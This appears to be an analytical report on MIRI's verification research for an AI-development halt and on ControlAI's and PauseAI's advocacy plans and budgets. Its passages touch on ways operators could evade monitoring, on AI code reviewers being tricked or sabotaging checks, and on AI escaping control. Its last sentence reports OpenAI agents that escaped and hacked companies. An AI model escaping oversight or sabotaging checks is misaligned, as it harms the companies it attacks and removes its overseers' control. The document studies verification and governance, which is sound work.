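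StopWatch, a daily publication, only partly fits MIRI's plans for 2026. MIRI had intended to respond more to the news, which StopWatch does, but also to produce less new material and help other people use what it had already made. It followed the second aim more closely with *The AI Doc*, a documentary that features two of its staff but that it did not produce. In March, MIRI urged its supporters to buy tickets for the opening weekend and said it might help pay if anyone wanted to buy out a theater.

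### The Technical Governance Team

In May 2026, MIRI's *Team* page listed four technical governance researchers and ten people with communications titles. The page probably undercounts communications staff, since it omits Sabien, who helped write *One Year Closer*. Four others had more general research titles. One of them, Max Harms, studies corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. So MIRI has far fewer people working on verification than on persuasion, even if it spends about the same on pay for research and outreach.

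The communications team writes for newcomers, the general public and policymakers. The TGT writes for policymakers, think tanks and other researchers, and does not aim to inform the general public. Since the second half of 2024, communications writers have helped the TGT finish its papers, and MIRI now publishes plain-language summaries of some of them for a wider audience.

Policymakers are on both lists, but MIRI reports that Bourgon, Soares and the TGT's researchers, rather than the communications team, have handled most of its contact with policymakers and national security professionals. The researchers also answer governments' requests for comment, and in 2024 and 2025 they took part in working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI. As a charity, MIRI can do only limited lobbying, but it can brief officials and explain its research to them.

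The TGT has been trying to do more of this. MIRI advertised for a policy adviser to join the team, preferably in Washington, at a salary of $100,000 to $300,000. The adviser would brief government offices, comment on draft legislation, turn broad proposals into bills, and do supporting research and writing. If MIRI books that salary as research, some of its research budget would go to persuasion.

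The TGT ran a fellowship in the summer of 2026, and one of its main aims was to find researchers to hire permanently. MIRI offered fellows $1,200 a week for eight weeks of full-time work. It planned for 5 to 20 fellows, whose stipends would cost between $48,000 and $192,000. The upper figure is nearly everything the projection allowed for research programs, but only slightly more than half of what MIRI had spent on advertising the year before.

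The fellowship also covered topics other than verification. MIRI's suggested projects included analyzing the US president's legal powers to halt AI development and identifying plausible AI accidents that could build support for stronger rules. MIRI's technical governance blog presents two fellowship projects, one on secure hardware for monitoring AI chips and one on how the growing use of computing power to run models, rather than train them, affects legal limits on training.

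At least one more person, Cath Ge-Wang, was due to contribute to MIRI's research on verification protocols, according to *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* from ERA, which runs a separate fellowship program. But in September, MIRI wrote in *Recommendations for People Getting into Technical AI Governance Research* (2026) that it had no plans to run another fellowship of its own in the near future.

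## What can verification research deliver so far?

MIRI's TGT has produced surveys, designs, a draft treaty and some software tests, but no device that an inspector could install now. It began with a survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, in which Scher and Thiergart (2024) asked how the American and Chinese governments could each check that the other was keeping an agreement on AI. They planned for a state that controls its own chips and would spend billions of dollars on cheating, and they wanted tools that would, for example, make a banned training run take that state more than a hundred times as long.

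The survey covers three tasks: locating chips, confirming that no large training run is under way, and certifying tests of AI models. Scher and Thiergart chose these tasks to show the range of available methods and did not claim that a treaty should aim for exactly these goals.

### Three tasks for inspectors

To help inspectors locate its AI chips, each state would first declare the data centers that house them and list the chips in a registry. Inspectors would then visit, check that a random sample of the listed chips is there, and set up cameras so that nobody could move chips unnoticed between visits. Inspectors could begin almost immediately with existing equipment. The first inventory would be hard because millions of AI chips already exist and nobody has kept a central record of them. New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones.

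Better hardware would let inspectors do some of this from a distance. A chip could exchange signals with servers around the world, and the delays would reveal roughly where it is. But the chip would identify itself with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips can protect such keys from a capable state. They expected more secure chips to take at least two years. A faster option is to seal an existing chip and a small trusted processor inside a case that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. They estimated that this would take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install. But technicians can only fit these cases to chips that inspectors have already found, so this option still depends on the inventory.

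To confirm that nobody is conducting a large training run, inspectors have to tell training apart from inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. The same chips can do both. Inspectors would first set aside data centers that lack the capacity for a large run. At the others, operators would log what the chips did, and inspectors would rerun a sample of the logged work to check the log. They would then add up the hours of verified work. If these accounted for nearly all the time the chips could have run, too little would remain for a banned training run. For this "compute accounting", the two governments would have to build a data center that both trust not to leak their secrets.

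Inspectors could use a cruder method sooner, by restricting the connections between chips. A group of, say, 128 chips would keep fast connections to one another but have only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could carry text to users but not the updates that a larger training run needs. Technicians could make the change with minor modifications to current equipment, and inspectors would need physical access but would not need to see the operator's code. Scher and Thiergart thought this method especially promising. They still considered verification as a whole difficult, because most methods are hard to make reliable against a determined state and better algorithms keep changing what inspectors have to look for.

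If one government submitted an AI model for testing, it would want to keep the model secret, and the other government would want proof that the right model had been submitted. Some Nvidia chips already offer a protected mode that can run code both sides have approved without exposing either side's data. Inspectors could use it to check that the model under test is the one the developer trained or deployed. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions soon but doubted that existing chips would withstand attacks by a state. Even perfectly secure chips would not be enough, because inspectors would also need good tests, and MIRI wrote in 2026 that AI abilities were still outpacing evaluators' capacity to measure them.

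Whistleblower programs and interviews could help with many such tasks and need no new technology. The vast majority of the methods in the survey needed years of research before they could be used. Scher and Thiergart still thought governments could probably verify many agreements, even ones needed very soon, if they were determined enough to give inspectors wide access where technology was missing.

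### MIRI's example agreement

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues applied these ideas to a halt in AI development by drafting a 15-article agreement with a running commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form its governing council, which could act only if both agreed. A technical body under the council would set detailed limits and coordinate inspections. It would have to share everything it learned with both governments, which would also do their own checks.

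The central limit is on the size of training runs. The agreement measures this in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual sums that chips perform.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with all code and data, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and only techniques from an approved list |
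| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The commentary describes the middle band as needing a report but no approval, which contradicts the article. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

The authors would have preferred to limit what an AI system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limited the number of training operations, which inspectors can count. They set the limit a little below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, to leave a buffer against better algorithms. If training efficiency keeps tripling each year, the historical trend that the authors cite from other researchers, the buffer lasts about a year, so a run at the limit could by now produce a model roughly as good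 as DeepSeek-V3. The head of the technical body could lower the limit at once, but after 30 days both governments would have to approve the change.

The lower limit is meant to leave hobbyists alone. At the paper's assumed rate of about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second for each Nvidia H100 chip, 16 chips would take about a week to reach the lower limit of 10²² operations and two years to reach the upper one. A data center with 100,000 chips could reach the upper limit in under three hours. The separate rule on further training covers the 50 to 100 existing models that already exceed the upper limit. Governments cannot recall the many models that developers have released for download, but they can stop people from making large improvements to them.

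The largest cluster that anyone could keep outside a monitored facility would be 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Authorities would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the rest would take up to two years. The draft article gives states only 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster, which is much stricter than the paper's own timetable.

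Satellites can spot the largest data centers by their power lines and waste heat. To find smaller ones, authorities would rely on compulsory reporting, sales records, whistleblowers and interviews with technicians. By one estimate, smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so sales records alone will not account for every chip. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models, though they might have to move the chips to a monitored building. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a declared data center, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

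At the declared sites, inspectors would begin with physical access, cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. They could also rerun some of the declared work. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to show that nobody is training a new AI than to show that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. That difficulty seemed manageable in August 2025, because it was not obvious that existing systems could contribute much to building superintelligence. Less than a year later, in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research by the time an agreement took effect, which would require inspectors to monitor inference closely as well.

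The agreement also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, improve AI chips, or help people escape monitoring. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. Its drafters are unhappy about restricting research but think a halt cannot last without it. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing operations needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of about seven. Another discovery like it could undermine the agreement's limits with little warning.

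A government that suspected a secret site could request an inspection, and the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. But the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. Read literally, the draft lets either country veto an inspection of its own territory. The procedure is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives states no right to refuse. A veto would itself arouse suspicion, but the gap is serious because the draft is meant for rivals who expect each other to cheat.

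In 2025, Scher and colleagues believed the agreement would be "technically sufficient if implemented today", though they expected further advances in AI to weaken it. They were judging their own design, which nobody has tried. They also wrote that the political will for the agreement did not exist, so they proposed building up to it in stages.

The United States and China would start research on verification in the first stage, before either government had accepted any limit on training. In that stage they would also issue a joint declaration on responsible AI and begin tracking chips. They would then open secure lines of communication, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems and announce large training runs in advance. Next they would negotiate the limits and test ways of monitoring chip use. The full agreement would take effect only after that, and it would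 give the world time to solve the safety problem before anyone built superintelligence.

### Checking declared work

The TGT had six papers at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul in July 2026. Apart from one on how governments could lose the option of a halt by waiting, they deal with ways to verify limits or with threats to them. Two describe parts of the same process, which Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes as a system that technicians could quickly fit to existing data centers. In outline it works like this:

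1. A device at the edge of the data center records the data going in and out and computes a hash of it. A hash is a short string of digits that changes if anyone alters the data.
2. Inspectors receive only the hashes. The operator stores the data.
3. Inspectors later pick some hashes at random, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility.
4. The facility repeats the declared computation and compares the result with the record. Each side provides computers that it trusts, and the two sides cross-check their results.

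Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed the recording device so that neither side has to trust the other's electronics. Simple optical splitters give the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave the building. The device also standardizes the timing and labeling of network traffic, to remove places where an operator could hide a message. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus comparatively little for parts.

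The device is still a design. It covers only the wires that pass through it, so other inspectors would have to make sure that no other connection exists. It would not prevent a secret computation inside the building, but it would make it hard to get the results out. That may be enough to make cheating pointless if the operator needs the results elsewhere. The paper concentrates on data centers that run language models for outside customers and leaves the repeated computation to other work.

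The way computers do arithmetic is an obstacle to that repetition. Chips round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and another machine may add the same numbers in a different order. If inspectors must accept an approximate match, an operator has some room to change the computation undetected. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) tested whether inspectors could get an exact match instead.

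Cankaya ran several families of language model repeatedly under fixed conditions, and nearly all of them gave identical results down to the last bit. The exceptions used routines that add up partial results in whatever order they arrive, which modern software rarely does. Cankaya then wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the arithmetic of four types of Nvidia chip, and tested it on Qwen3-4B, a small language model. The program matched all four chips exactly for one of the model's two main building blocks, and matched all 71 million numbers compared for the other, more complicated block. Inspectors would therefore not need the same chips as the operator, but they would need a record of the chip type, the exact model, the software versions, how the operator divided the work among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together.

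Inspectors also don't have to repeat much of the work. If a fraction p of the operator's records is false and inspectors check k records at random, their chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding a false one, however many records the data center has produced. Cankaya estimates that checking this many records a day would take about three server processors, or about 275 in a pessimistic case with more and longer records. Imitating the chips' exact arithmetic would probably multiply both figures by at least ten. Even a few thousand processors would cost little compared with a large AI data center.

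These are the TGT's strongest test results, but they cover inference on Nvidia chips, while the agreement mainly concerns training. Training software uses the order-dependent routines more often, though according to Cankaya the developers of the largest models already prefer safer alternatives because they make training more stable and easier to reproduce. Most leading models also have a more complex structure than the one the program imitates, but Cankaya expects the method to extend to them. An exact match shows only that the operator did the declared work, so inspectors would still have to rule out undeclared work.

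### Looking for undeclared work

One way to look for undeclared training is to monitor how chips behave. Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari built a classifier, a program that sorts computing jobs into types. According to MIRI, it detects training from a chip's memory use and power consumption, without reading what is on the chip. Rahman and Tajdari also describe how to build classifiers that would recognize disguised training. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that earlier classifiers identified AI training correctly 95 percent of the time across ten model designs. Those results came from cooperative data centers, and Ansari notes that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against an operator trying to fool them.

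The classifier's 95 percent accuracy could also mean many false alarms in a busy data center. If it misclassified 5 percent of harmless jobs, it would flag 500 of every 10,000 harmless jobs. Inspectors could use it to decide which jobs to rerun, but a flag would not prove a violation.

Training spread over many small sites weakens limits on compute. According to MIRI, Rahman proposes countering this with chip tracking, whistleblower programs and limits on unregistered hardware. The example agreement contains versions of all three, including the 16-chip limit, and also restricts research on this kind of training.

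### Verifying limits on research

Research is harder to inspect than chips. Scher cites an analysis by Barnett, which found that developers worked out around half of the innovations behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size. But researchers usually need larger experiments to learn whether an idea still works in a big model, and these are easier to detect. Few people have the necessary skills, probably tens of thousands worldwide.

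Scher lists 28 methods that might help. Eight are for finding secret projects, including rewards for whistleblowers, intelligence work, and search warrants from an international judge. Twelve apply to organizations known to do similar work, such as today's AI companies, which might have to accept resident auditors and automatic reviews of their code. Five concern what declared chips are doing, and three would keep powerful AI systems and algorithms from spreading.

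Some verification methods have a long record in other fields. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and the Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. Automatic code review is less mature for this purpose. Inspectors would need to know that the review happens every time, that nobody can trick the AI system doing it, and that the system is not sabotaging the check.

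Scher guesses that making this research illegal would reduce the effort put into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Such a reduction would greatly slow progress without ending it. The ban would have less effect if AI systems did most of the research, because they are easy to copy and much harder to detect than people. But governments could monitor AI systems far more closely than they could ethically monitor human researchers.

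### How outside researchers judge the technology

In July 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford published *Verification for International AI Governance*, a long report on the same problem by Harack, Trager and colleagues. It deliberately makes the pessimistic assumptions that developers could train large models across many sites with little loss, that algorithms might improve quickly, and that states would use AI for secret purposes that a treaty might still have to cover.

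Researchers studying verification report three main findings. States could verify many agreements on AI without speculative advances in technology, in some cases with existing hardware and in others after major investment. Some activities would remain very hard to verify for both political and technical reasons, above all the detailed behavior of mobile AI devices such as weapons. Research and policy work in the near future could make later agreements easier by reducing their costs and the security worries they raise.

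A halt depends mostly on rules about what data centers may compute. In their Oxford report, Harack and colleagues rate such rules as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. One workable scheme would need special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centers and a separate data center, verified by both sides, where they could run checks without exposing secrets. The TGT is designing something similar, though the two efforts are not fully independent, since Scher co-wrote the Oxford report.

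The rating seems to conflict with MIRI's view that its agreement would have been technically sufficient in 2025. Much of the difference probably comes from what each group would ask of states. MIRI's draft would require states to admit foreign inspectors to data centers and shut down chips the inspectors could not verify, whereas Harack and colleagues looked for methods that let sensitive work continue in secret. If that explains the difference, a halt might be verifiable now for governments that would accept heavy intrusion and idle chips, and some years from now for governments that would not.

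Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), at the think tank RAND and elsewhere, were similarly cautious about the hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which draws on interviews with 18 experts, describes six layers of checks, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. Three of them, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work, need relatively little preparation, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The other three use security features inside chips, taps on the connections between chips, and sensors for things like power use. The researchers expect that states could get around these three until engineers make substantial progress.

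Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty needs most are the least mature. They include chips that count their own operations, and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model.

| What has to be ready | Estimated time | Who estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections of declared data centers | Could start almost immediately | Scher and Thiergart |
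| Demonstration model of the recording device | A few months for a small team | Cankaya and colleagues |
| Trusted processor fitted to existing chips to report their location | 1 to 2 years, plus about 1 year to make and fit | Scher and Thiergart |
| Secure monitoring inside chips | 2 to 5 years, plus 1 to 2 years to adapt chips already under tracking | Scher and colleagues |
| Chips that count their own operations | 18 months to 4 years, plus 4 years to spread widely | Ansari |
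| Verified rules for data centers in general | A few years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |

Scher and colleagues and Ansari both take their development times for on-chip tools from one 2024 study by Aarne, Fist and Withers at the Center for a New American Security, so the two figures do not confirm each other. Scher and colleagues, writing in late 2025, knew of no significant progress since that study, so they counted the two to five years from then. In most rows, the development time is counted only from when someone begins serious work.

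Cost estimates are rarer. MIRI could easily pay a small team for a few months from its budget of about $8 million a year. Equipping the world's AI data centers for verification, or adding new security features to chips, would take money and cooperation from governments and chip companies.

### Who else does this research

The TGT, with about four researchers, is a small part of this field. The Oxford report has authors from more than 20 institutions, including Stanford, Harvard and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The RAND paper was written with researchers from the University of Bristol and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. Another group works on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, in which a secure processor added to AI chips can enforce agreed rules. Its agenda, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), calls for an open processor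 design and for seals and cameras that would reveal tampering with chips already in use.

Even the TGT's list of papers includes a good deal of outside work. The recording-device paper lists affiliations with the training program MATS, the Oxford Hardware AI Governance Lab, SaferAI, Martian and RWTH Aachen University, but none with MIRI. It also builds directly on earlier proposals from RAND and Oxford. To imitate Nvidia's chips, Cankaya relied on other researchers' measurements of how the chips add numbers.

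MIRI can therefore leave most of the chip engineering and general surveys of what states could verify to others. It would be harder to replace on questions specific to a long halt. Baker and colleagues cover uses of thousands of chips over several months, so they don't cover an algorithm developed on eight chips, and they leave open which technical rules would achieve a government's aims. MIRI's Technical Governance Team has proposed such rules for a halt and begun to work out how to verify limits on small-scale research.

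Baker and colleagues also call for pilot programs and for experts to try to defeat the proposed systems. A small research group can plan these trials, but to run them it needs a company or government to give it access to a data center.

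## How do other groups that want a halt divide their effort?

ControlAI and PauseAI put nearly all their money and staff into persuasion and leave verification research to others. ControlAI briefs lawmakers because it thinks most have never heard the argument that AI could cause human extinction, while PauseAI organizes voters because it thinks lawmakers who accept that argument still have no political reason to act.

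### ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan

Under its Direct Institutional Plan, ControlAI first designs policies against ASI and the technologies that lead to it. It then informs everyone involved in the democratic process, from lawmakers and civil servants to journalists, and asks them to take a position on those policies. ControlAI wrote the plan so that any citizen or organization could follow it independently.

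ControlAI's policies would ban the deliberate development of ASI, forbid precursors such as AI that can hack or automate AI research, and require developers of advanced AI to hold a license. Before running an AI, a company would have to show that the AI will not use forbidden abilities. ControlAI wants individual countries to adopt these rules first and then build toward a treaty. It has drafted bills for the United Kingdom and the United States, and Perrigo reports that both countries now have bills that seek a ban.

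States would find it hard to verify a treaty built on these rules, because the rules limit an AI's abilities, whereas MIRI's draft limits the size of training runs. ControlAI's rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, but a rival government would still need some way to judge the proof.

ControlAI ran three campaigns in quick succession after its founding in October 2023, one of them against deepfakes, but has worked only on extinction risk since the end of 2024. Miotti and colleagues now count it as a failure if staff spend time promoting concerns such as job losses or autonomous weapons. They cite environmentalism as a cautionary example. They think the movement welcomed anyone with warm feelings about nature, became entangled with anti-capitalist groups and ended up opposing useful technologies such as nuclear power.

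ControlAI had 9 to 15 full-time employees over 2025 and early 2026, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. (lgonza acknowledges a conflict of interest as a member of Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded.) About three of the employees briefed parliamentarians in the UK, another covered Canada, and slightly more than one covered the US Congress. So about five people held most of the meetings with lawmakers, while the organization also bought advertising, approached journalists and video creators, and built online tools that help citizens write to their representatives. ControlAI calls its budget small in its report on 2025.

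ControlAI runs this work like a sales department, giving each project a number to raise, such as how many lawmakers have signed a campaign statement. Once that was going well, it added a harder target, the number of lawmakers who publicly mention extinction risk or the need to prevent ASI after a ControlAI briefing. Recent graduates can work on targets like this, so ControlAI expects to grow without finding rare talent. Miotti and colleagues contrast this approach with MIRI's book, which they admire but say Yudkowsky and Soares cannot repeat every week.

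Clear targets can also mislead, since giving a signature is much easier for a lawmaker than voting for an expensive law. A reader of the plan asked how ControlAI would avoid pursuing its numerical targets for their own sake. One author replied that the group had changed its goals before to bring them closer to what it wanted.

### Why ControlAI calls awareness the bottleneck

Presidents, ministers and their officials would have to negotiate a halt. Miotti and colleagues think they seldom take a bold position on their own. They respond to colleagues, family, the news, the legislature and the next election. ControlAI therefore wants them to hear the same warning from many sources at once, because a demand from one small faction is easy to ignore.

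According to Miotti and colleagues, politicians don't know about the danger because the experts who fear it have not told them plainly. Many researchers at AI companies worry about extinction in private but rarely mention it in public, and company leaders prefer to talk about milder risks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When a US senator asked whether this referred to jobs, Altman discussed employment without correcting the senator. If silence is the cause, the remedy takes little effort, and ControlAI says a single honest conversation is often enough to win a lawmaker's support.

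Most of that experience is with legislators, though, who would not negotiate a treaty. lgonza counts at least 530 meetings in UK transparency records between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. ControlAI has briefed the prime minister's office and plans to approach more of the executive branch. It has little evidence so far that ministers, who are responsible for the economy and national defense, respond as readily as backbenchers do.

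### What $50 million a year would buy

Miotti and colleagues estimate that ControlAI needs about $50 million a year for a real chance at an international ban, though they say the true figure could be from $30 million to $80 million.

| Area | Plan at $50 million a year |
|---|---|
| US Congress | About 18 full-time advocates, enough to meet every member within three to six months |
| US federal agencies | Briefings for offices that handle national security and international affairs |
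| US states | About 6 staff for legislatures in a few priority states |
| Other countries | More than three times the current UK effort, and an effort as large as today's UK one in every other G7 country and the EU's institutions |
| Advertising | $16 million for ads, plus about 6 marketing staff |
| Grassroots work | Coaching for local leaders, money for events, and help for new groups |
| Policy | A team that drafts definitions of superintelligence, treaty proposals and national bills, with help from parliamentary lawyers |
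| Journalists, academics and other public figures | Probably one team, covering English-speaking countries |

The published breakdown has no line for verification technology. ControlAI's policy team would describe how a treaty could work, and its advocates would explain to officials how states could enforce one, but nobody would build or test the verification tools. Miotti and colleagues write that negotiating, implementing and enforcing a ban is more than a single nonprofit can do and needs "the weight of nations". They seem to expect that governments will pay for the rest if they want a ban badly enough.

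Such governments could probably fund secure monitoring hardware easily, but it takes years to develop however much they spend. ControlAI's plan works best if other organizations have already started developing the hardware, or if governments are willing to rely at first on intrusive inspections and on keeping chips idle.

Advertising is the only large item the plan prices. At a typical YouTube rate of about $9 per thousand views, $16 million buys roughly 1.8 billion views, and ControlAI expects about 2 billion in the United States, ten times its current reach. Its rule of thumb is that a person has to see a message at least 7 to 10 times to remember it. Spread over every American adult, 2 billion views come to between seven and eight each, which is barely enough for one message, and ControlAI has several. More realistically, it would show the ads about 30 times each to a tenth of adults.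 That could create a large informed minority, but not the awareness throughout society that the plan says a ban requires.

The advertising would also recruit supporters. ControlAI had 180,000 email subscribers when it published the plan and hopes to reach 2 million within a year of getting the money. About 2 percent of subscribers act when asked to contact their lawmakers, so a list of 2 million would produce about 40,000 messages per appeal. That would average about 90 per House seat if every subscriber were American, but ControlAI would concentrate on selected states, possibly swing states, where it thinks this many messages could get the attention of election campaigns.

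A reader asked whether a third, fourth or fifth person briefing Congress would do as well as the first. Miotti expects new staff to do at least as well, because they inherit a tested briefing and can point to lawmakers who have already signed. This is plausible, but the politicians who agreed to early meetings may have been the most receptive. Another reader wanted at least 90 percent of the growth to go to the United States, arguing that Congress pays little attention to laws passed abroad. One of the plan's authors replied that two or three highly motivated middle powers could get negotiations started, and that nobody knows in advance which countries those will be.

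ControlAI expects to need less money than ordinary political campaigns because almost nobody wants to die from ASI. In contrast, American campaigns over abortion spent roughly $400 million in 2024 as each side tried to outspend the other. But people who doubt that ASI would kill them can still oppose a ban, and AI companies have a lot to lose from one. Miotti cites nearly $130 million paid to Washington lobbyists for AI-related work in 2025, and a political fund opposed to AI regulation that had raised more than $125 million. Each sum is more than twice what ControlAI hopes to spend worldwide. Miotti doubts that more money for ControlAI would provoke much more opposition, since the companies are increasing their lobbying anyway.

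### The 10 percent estimate

Miotti and colleagues give themselves about a 10 percent chance of success at $50 million a year and about 30 percent at $500 million. By these figures, the first $50 million buys ten percentage points and the next $450 million buys twenty, so each additional point costs more than four times as much. They say in a footnote that the probabilities came mostly from gut feeling, after they had thought about six barriers:

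- ControlAI has to keep a good internal culture while growing extremely fast.
- Its cautious estimates, such as how many views a dollar buys, have to hold.
- The approach has to work at this scale, and donors have to keep paying if a ban takes more than a year.
- ASI has to become one of the ten most prominent issues in the United States and two or three other major countries.
- Governments that champion a ban have to understand the danger well enough to act effectively.
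- The United States, China and other major powers have to join and try to enforce the ban worldwide. If China or others stay out, the remaining coalition has to be strong enough to deter them.

The plan's original title included the 10 percent claim, and some readers objected that the footnote was the only argument for it. One asked why the larger budget should give a 30 percent chance rather than 3 percent or 0.3 percent. Another said readers could learn little from the number unless the plan's authors had a record of accurate forecasts. Others defended the practice, noting that people who write about AI risk often use rough probabilities to express their confidence.

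One co-author replied that they and Miotti had guessed separately and both arrived at about 10 and 30 percent. The co-author had started by giving each barrier a probability, assuming that ControlAI had passed the earlier ones. This began to seem too formal, because a forecaster can make the total as low as they like by listing more barriers. The co-author then went back to intuition, which by then gave a lower figure than it had at the start. The authors also changed the title.

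They were right to change it, and agreement between two leaders of the same organization adds little support. Their list of barriers is more useful than their total, because readers can insert their own numbers. For ControlAI to have a 10 percent chance overall, its chance of passing each of the six barriers must average about 68 percent. If it had an 80 percent chance at each of the first five, it would need about a 30 percent chance at the last one, where major powers join or a coalition deters the holdouts. Someone who put that last chance at 3 percent would get a total of 1 percent.

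Verification mainly addresses that last barrier, since rival governments may not join a ban they cannot check. Better verification tools could therefore raise ControlAI's estimate, though its budget does not include them.

### Would alarmed governments race instead?

Some readers thought the plan could make the danger worse. One pointed out that warnings about AI had helped lead to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic. Elon Musk, for example, wrote in early emails that he feared extinction, and then helped start OpenAI. The reader expected politicians to react the same way once they understood how powerful AI could become, and to race for military and social control. The reader argued that only a mass movement able to overrule the people at the top could be trusted to stop this.

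One of the plan's authors answered that the founders had kept doing what they already did, with Altman, an entrepreneur, starting a company and Amodei, an AI researcher, continuing to research AI. The author thought democratic decisions would favor caution if the many people who share in them understood the risk, and argued that ASI should not tempt leaders who understand it, since it would escape their control and probably kill them.

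The critic pointed out that the argument from habit can also support the critic's side, because politicians are used to seeking power. A defense official who has spent a career trying to stay ahead of China may hear a warning about ASI and ask for a larger budget. Sharing decisions among many people can slow a treaty as easily as an arms race. Another reader cited limits on nuclear weapons as a political success and was told that politics had also created the weapons. Governments negotiated those limits after building the weapons, but if the pessimists are right about ASI, nobody will be left to negotiate after it is built.

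It matters a lot whether an official remembers that nobody could control ASI, or only that it would be immensely powerful. ControlAI's narrow message helps because advocates who talk only about extinction are less likely to leave out the loss of control. But they cannot determine what officials remember from a short meeting.

The same author also replied that mass awareness was necessary, whatever its risks. The author believed that everyone would die without a global ban and knew of no plan for a robust ban that could work without mass awareness. Someone less certain of extinction would still have to consider how much a failed campaign might speed up the race.

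One supporter of the plan thought the backfire would be limited because many powerful people already know about AI. This is probably the best answer to the objection. Governments and companies are already competing, so they have heard the argument for racing, but many have never heard one for stopping.

### PauseAI's movement

PauseAI explains differently why there is no pause. In its theory of change, it says that 86 percent of AI researchers consider the problem of controlling AI real and important, and that most of the public already wants AI to slow down. It blames companies and countries racing for profit and power, people underestimating how fast AI is improving, and the psychological difficulty of taking in extreme danger.

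The agreement it describes is fairly shallow, since a researcher can consider the control problem important without wanting a pause. Wiblin (2026) makes a similar point about the public in *Feel powerless about AI risk*, an article for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours. Large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but the issue is not yet extremely important to them. ControlAI could reply that few of these people have heard the specific argument about extinction. Surveys could help show whether they would rank the issue higher after hearing it.

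PauseAI's account is also closer to ControlAI's than it first appears, because PauseAI says in its theory of change that politicians lack information and an emotional grasp of the danger. In mid-2026, da Rui and Fournes put more weight on incentives. They accept that many leaders and citizens don't know about the risk and need to be told. They say others know about it but consider the race unstoppable, and need to see a way out, including the technical means to make a pause work. They also say a few would gamble everyone's lives to win the race, so a treaty has to bind them.

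Da Rui and Fournes think a pause requires five things at once: a public mandate that politicians can see, agreement among experts and other elites, political will in several major powers, a ready-to-use technical framework, and people prepared to turn a crisis into action. PauseAI works on the public mandate, political will in the major powers, and preparing for a crisis. It leaves elite agreement to credible experts and the technical framework to policy organizations, naming ControlAI and MIRI. ControlAI does not research verification either, so that research falls to MIRI and to researchers at places like Oxford and RAND. PauseAI's UK chapter generally defers to groups such as MIRI for draft treaty texts.

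PauseAI wants to build a movement before it needs one. It expects its best chance to come suddenly, perhaps after an AI accident, when many people briefly want to act. Da Rui and Fournes take this idea from the writers Mark and Paul Engler, who argue that only an existing movement can take advantage of such a moment. Organizers cannot quickly create the relationships that bring people in. Da Rui and Fournes cite Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous American civil rights campaign in 1964. All the applicants believed in the cause, but those who went were more likely to know other participants and to have organized before.

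They also argue that waiting will make a pause harder. Governments are building AI into defense and public services, which will make them more dependent on the companies they would have to restrain. AI companies already influence policymakers and may later use their own systems to shape public opinion.

To grow quickly, PauseAI asks each organizer to train others, who can then start new groups. A software tool lets supporters send a personalized email to a politician in under a minute. PauseAI has also built a system for responding quickly to events and has used it once, for a broadcast after the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. Volunteers said the broadcast helped them understand and explain the news, which is a modest test of PauseAI's plan to use a crisis to bring about a treaty. By July 2026, OpenAI's escaped agents were hacking companies, a much more serious event of the kind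 PauseAI is preparing for. PauseAI then had only enough money to last until October.

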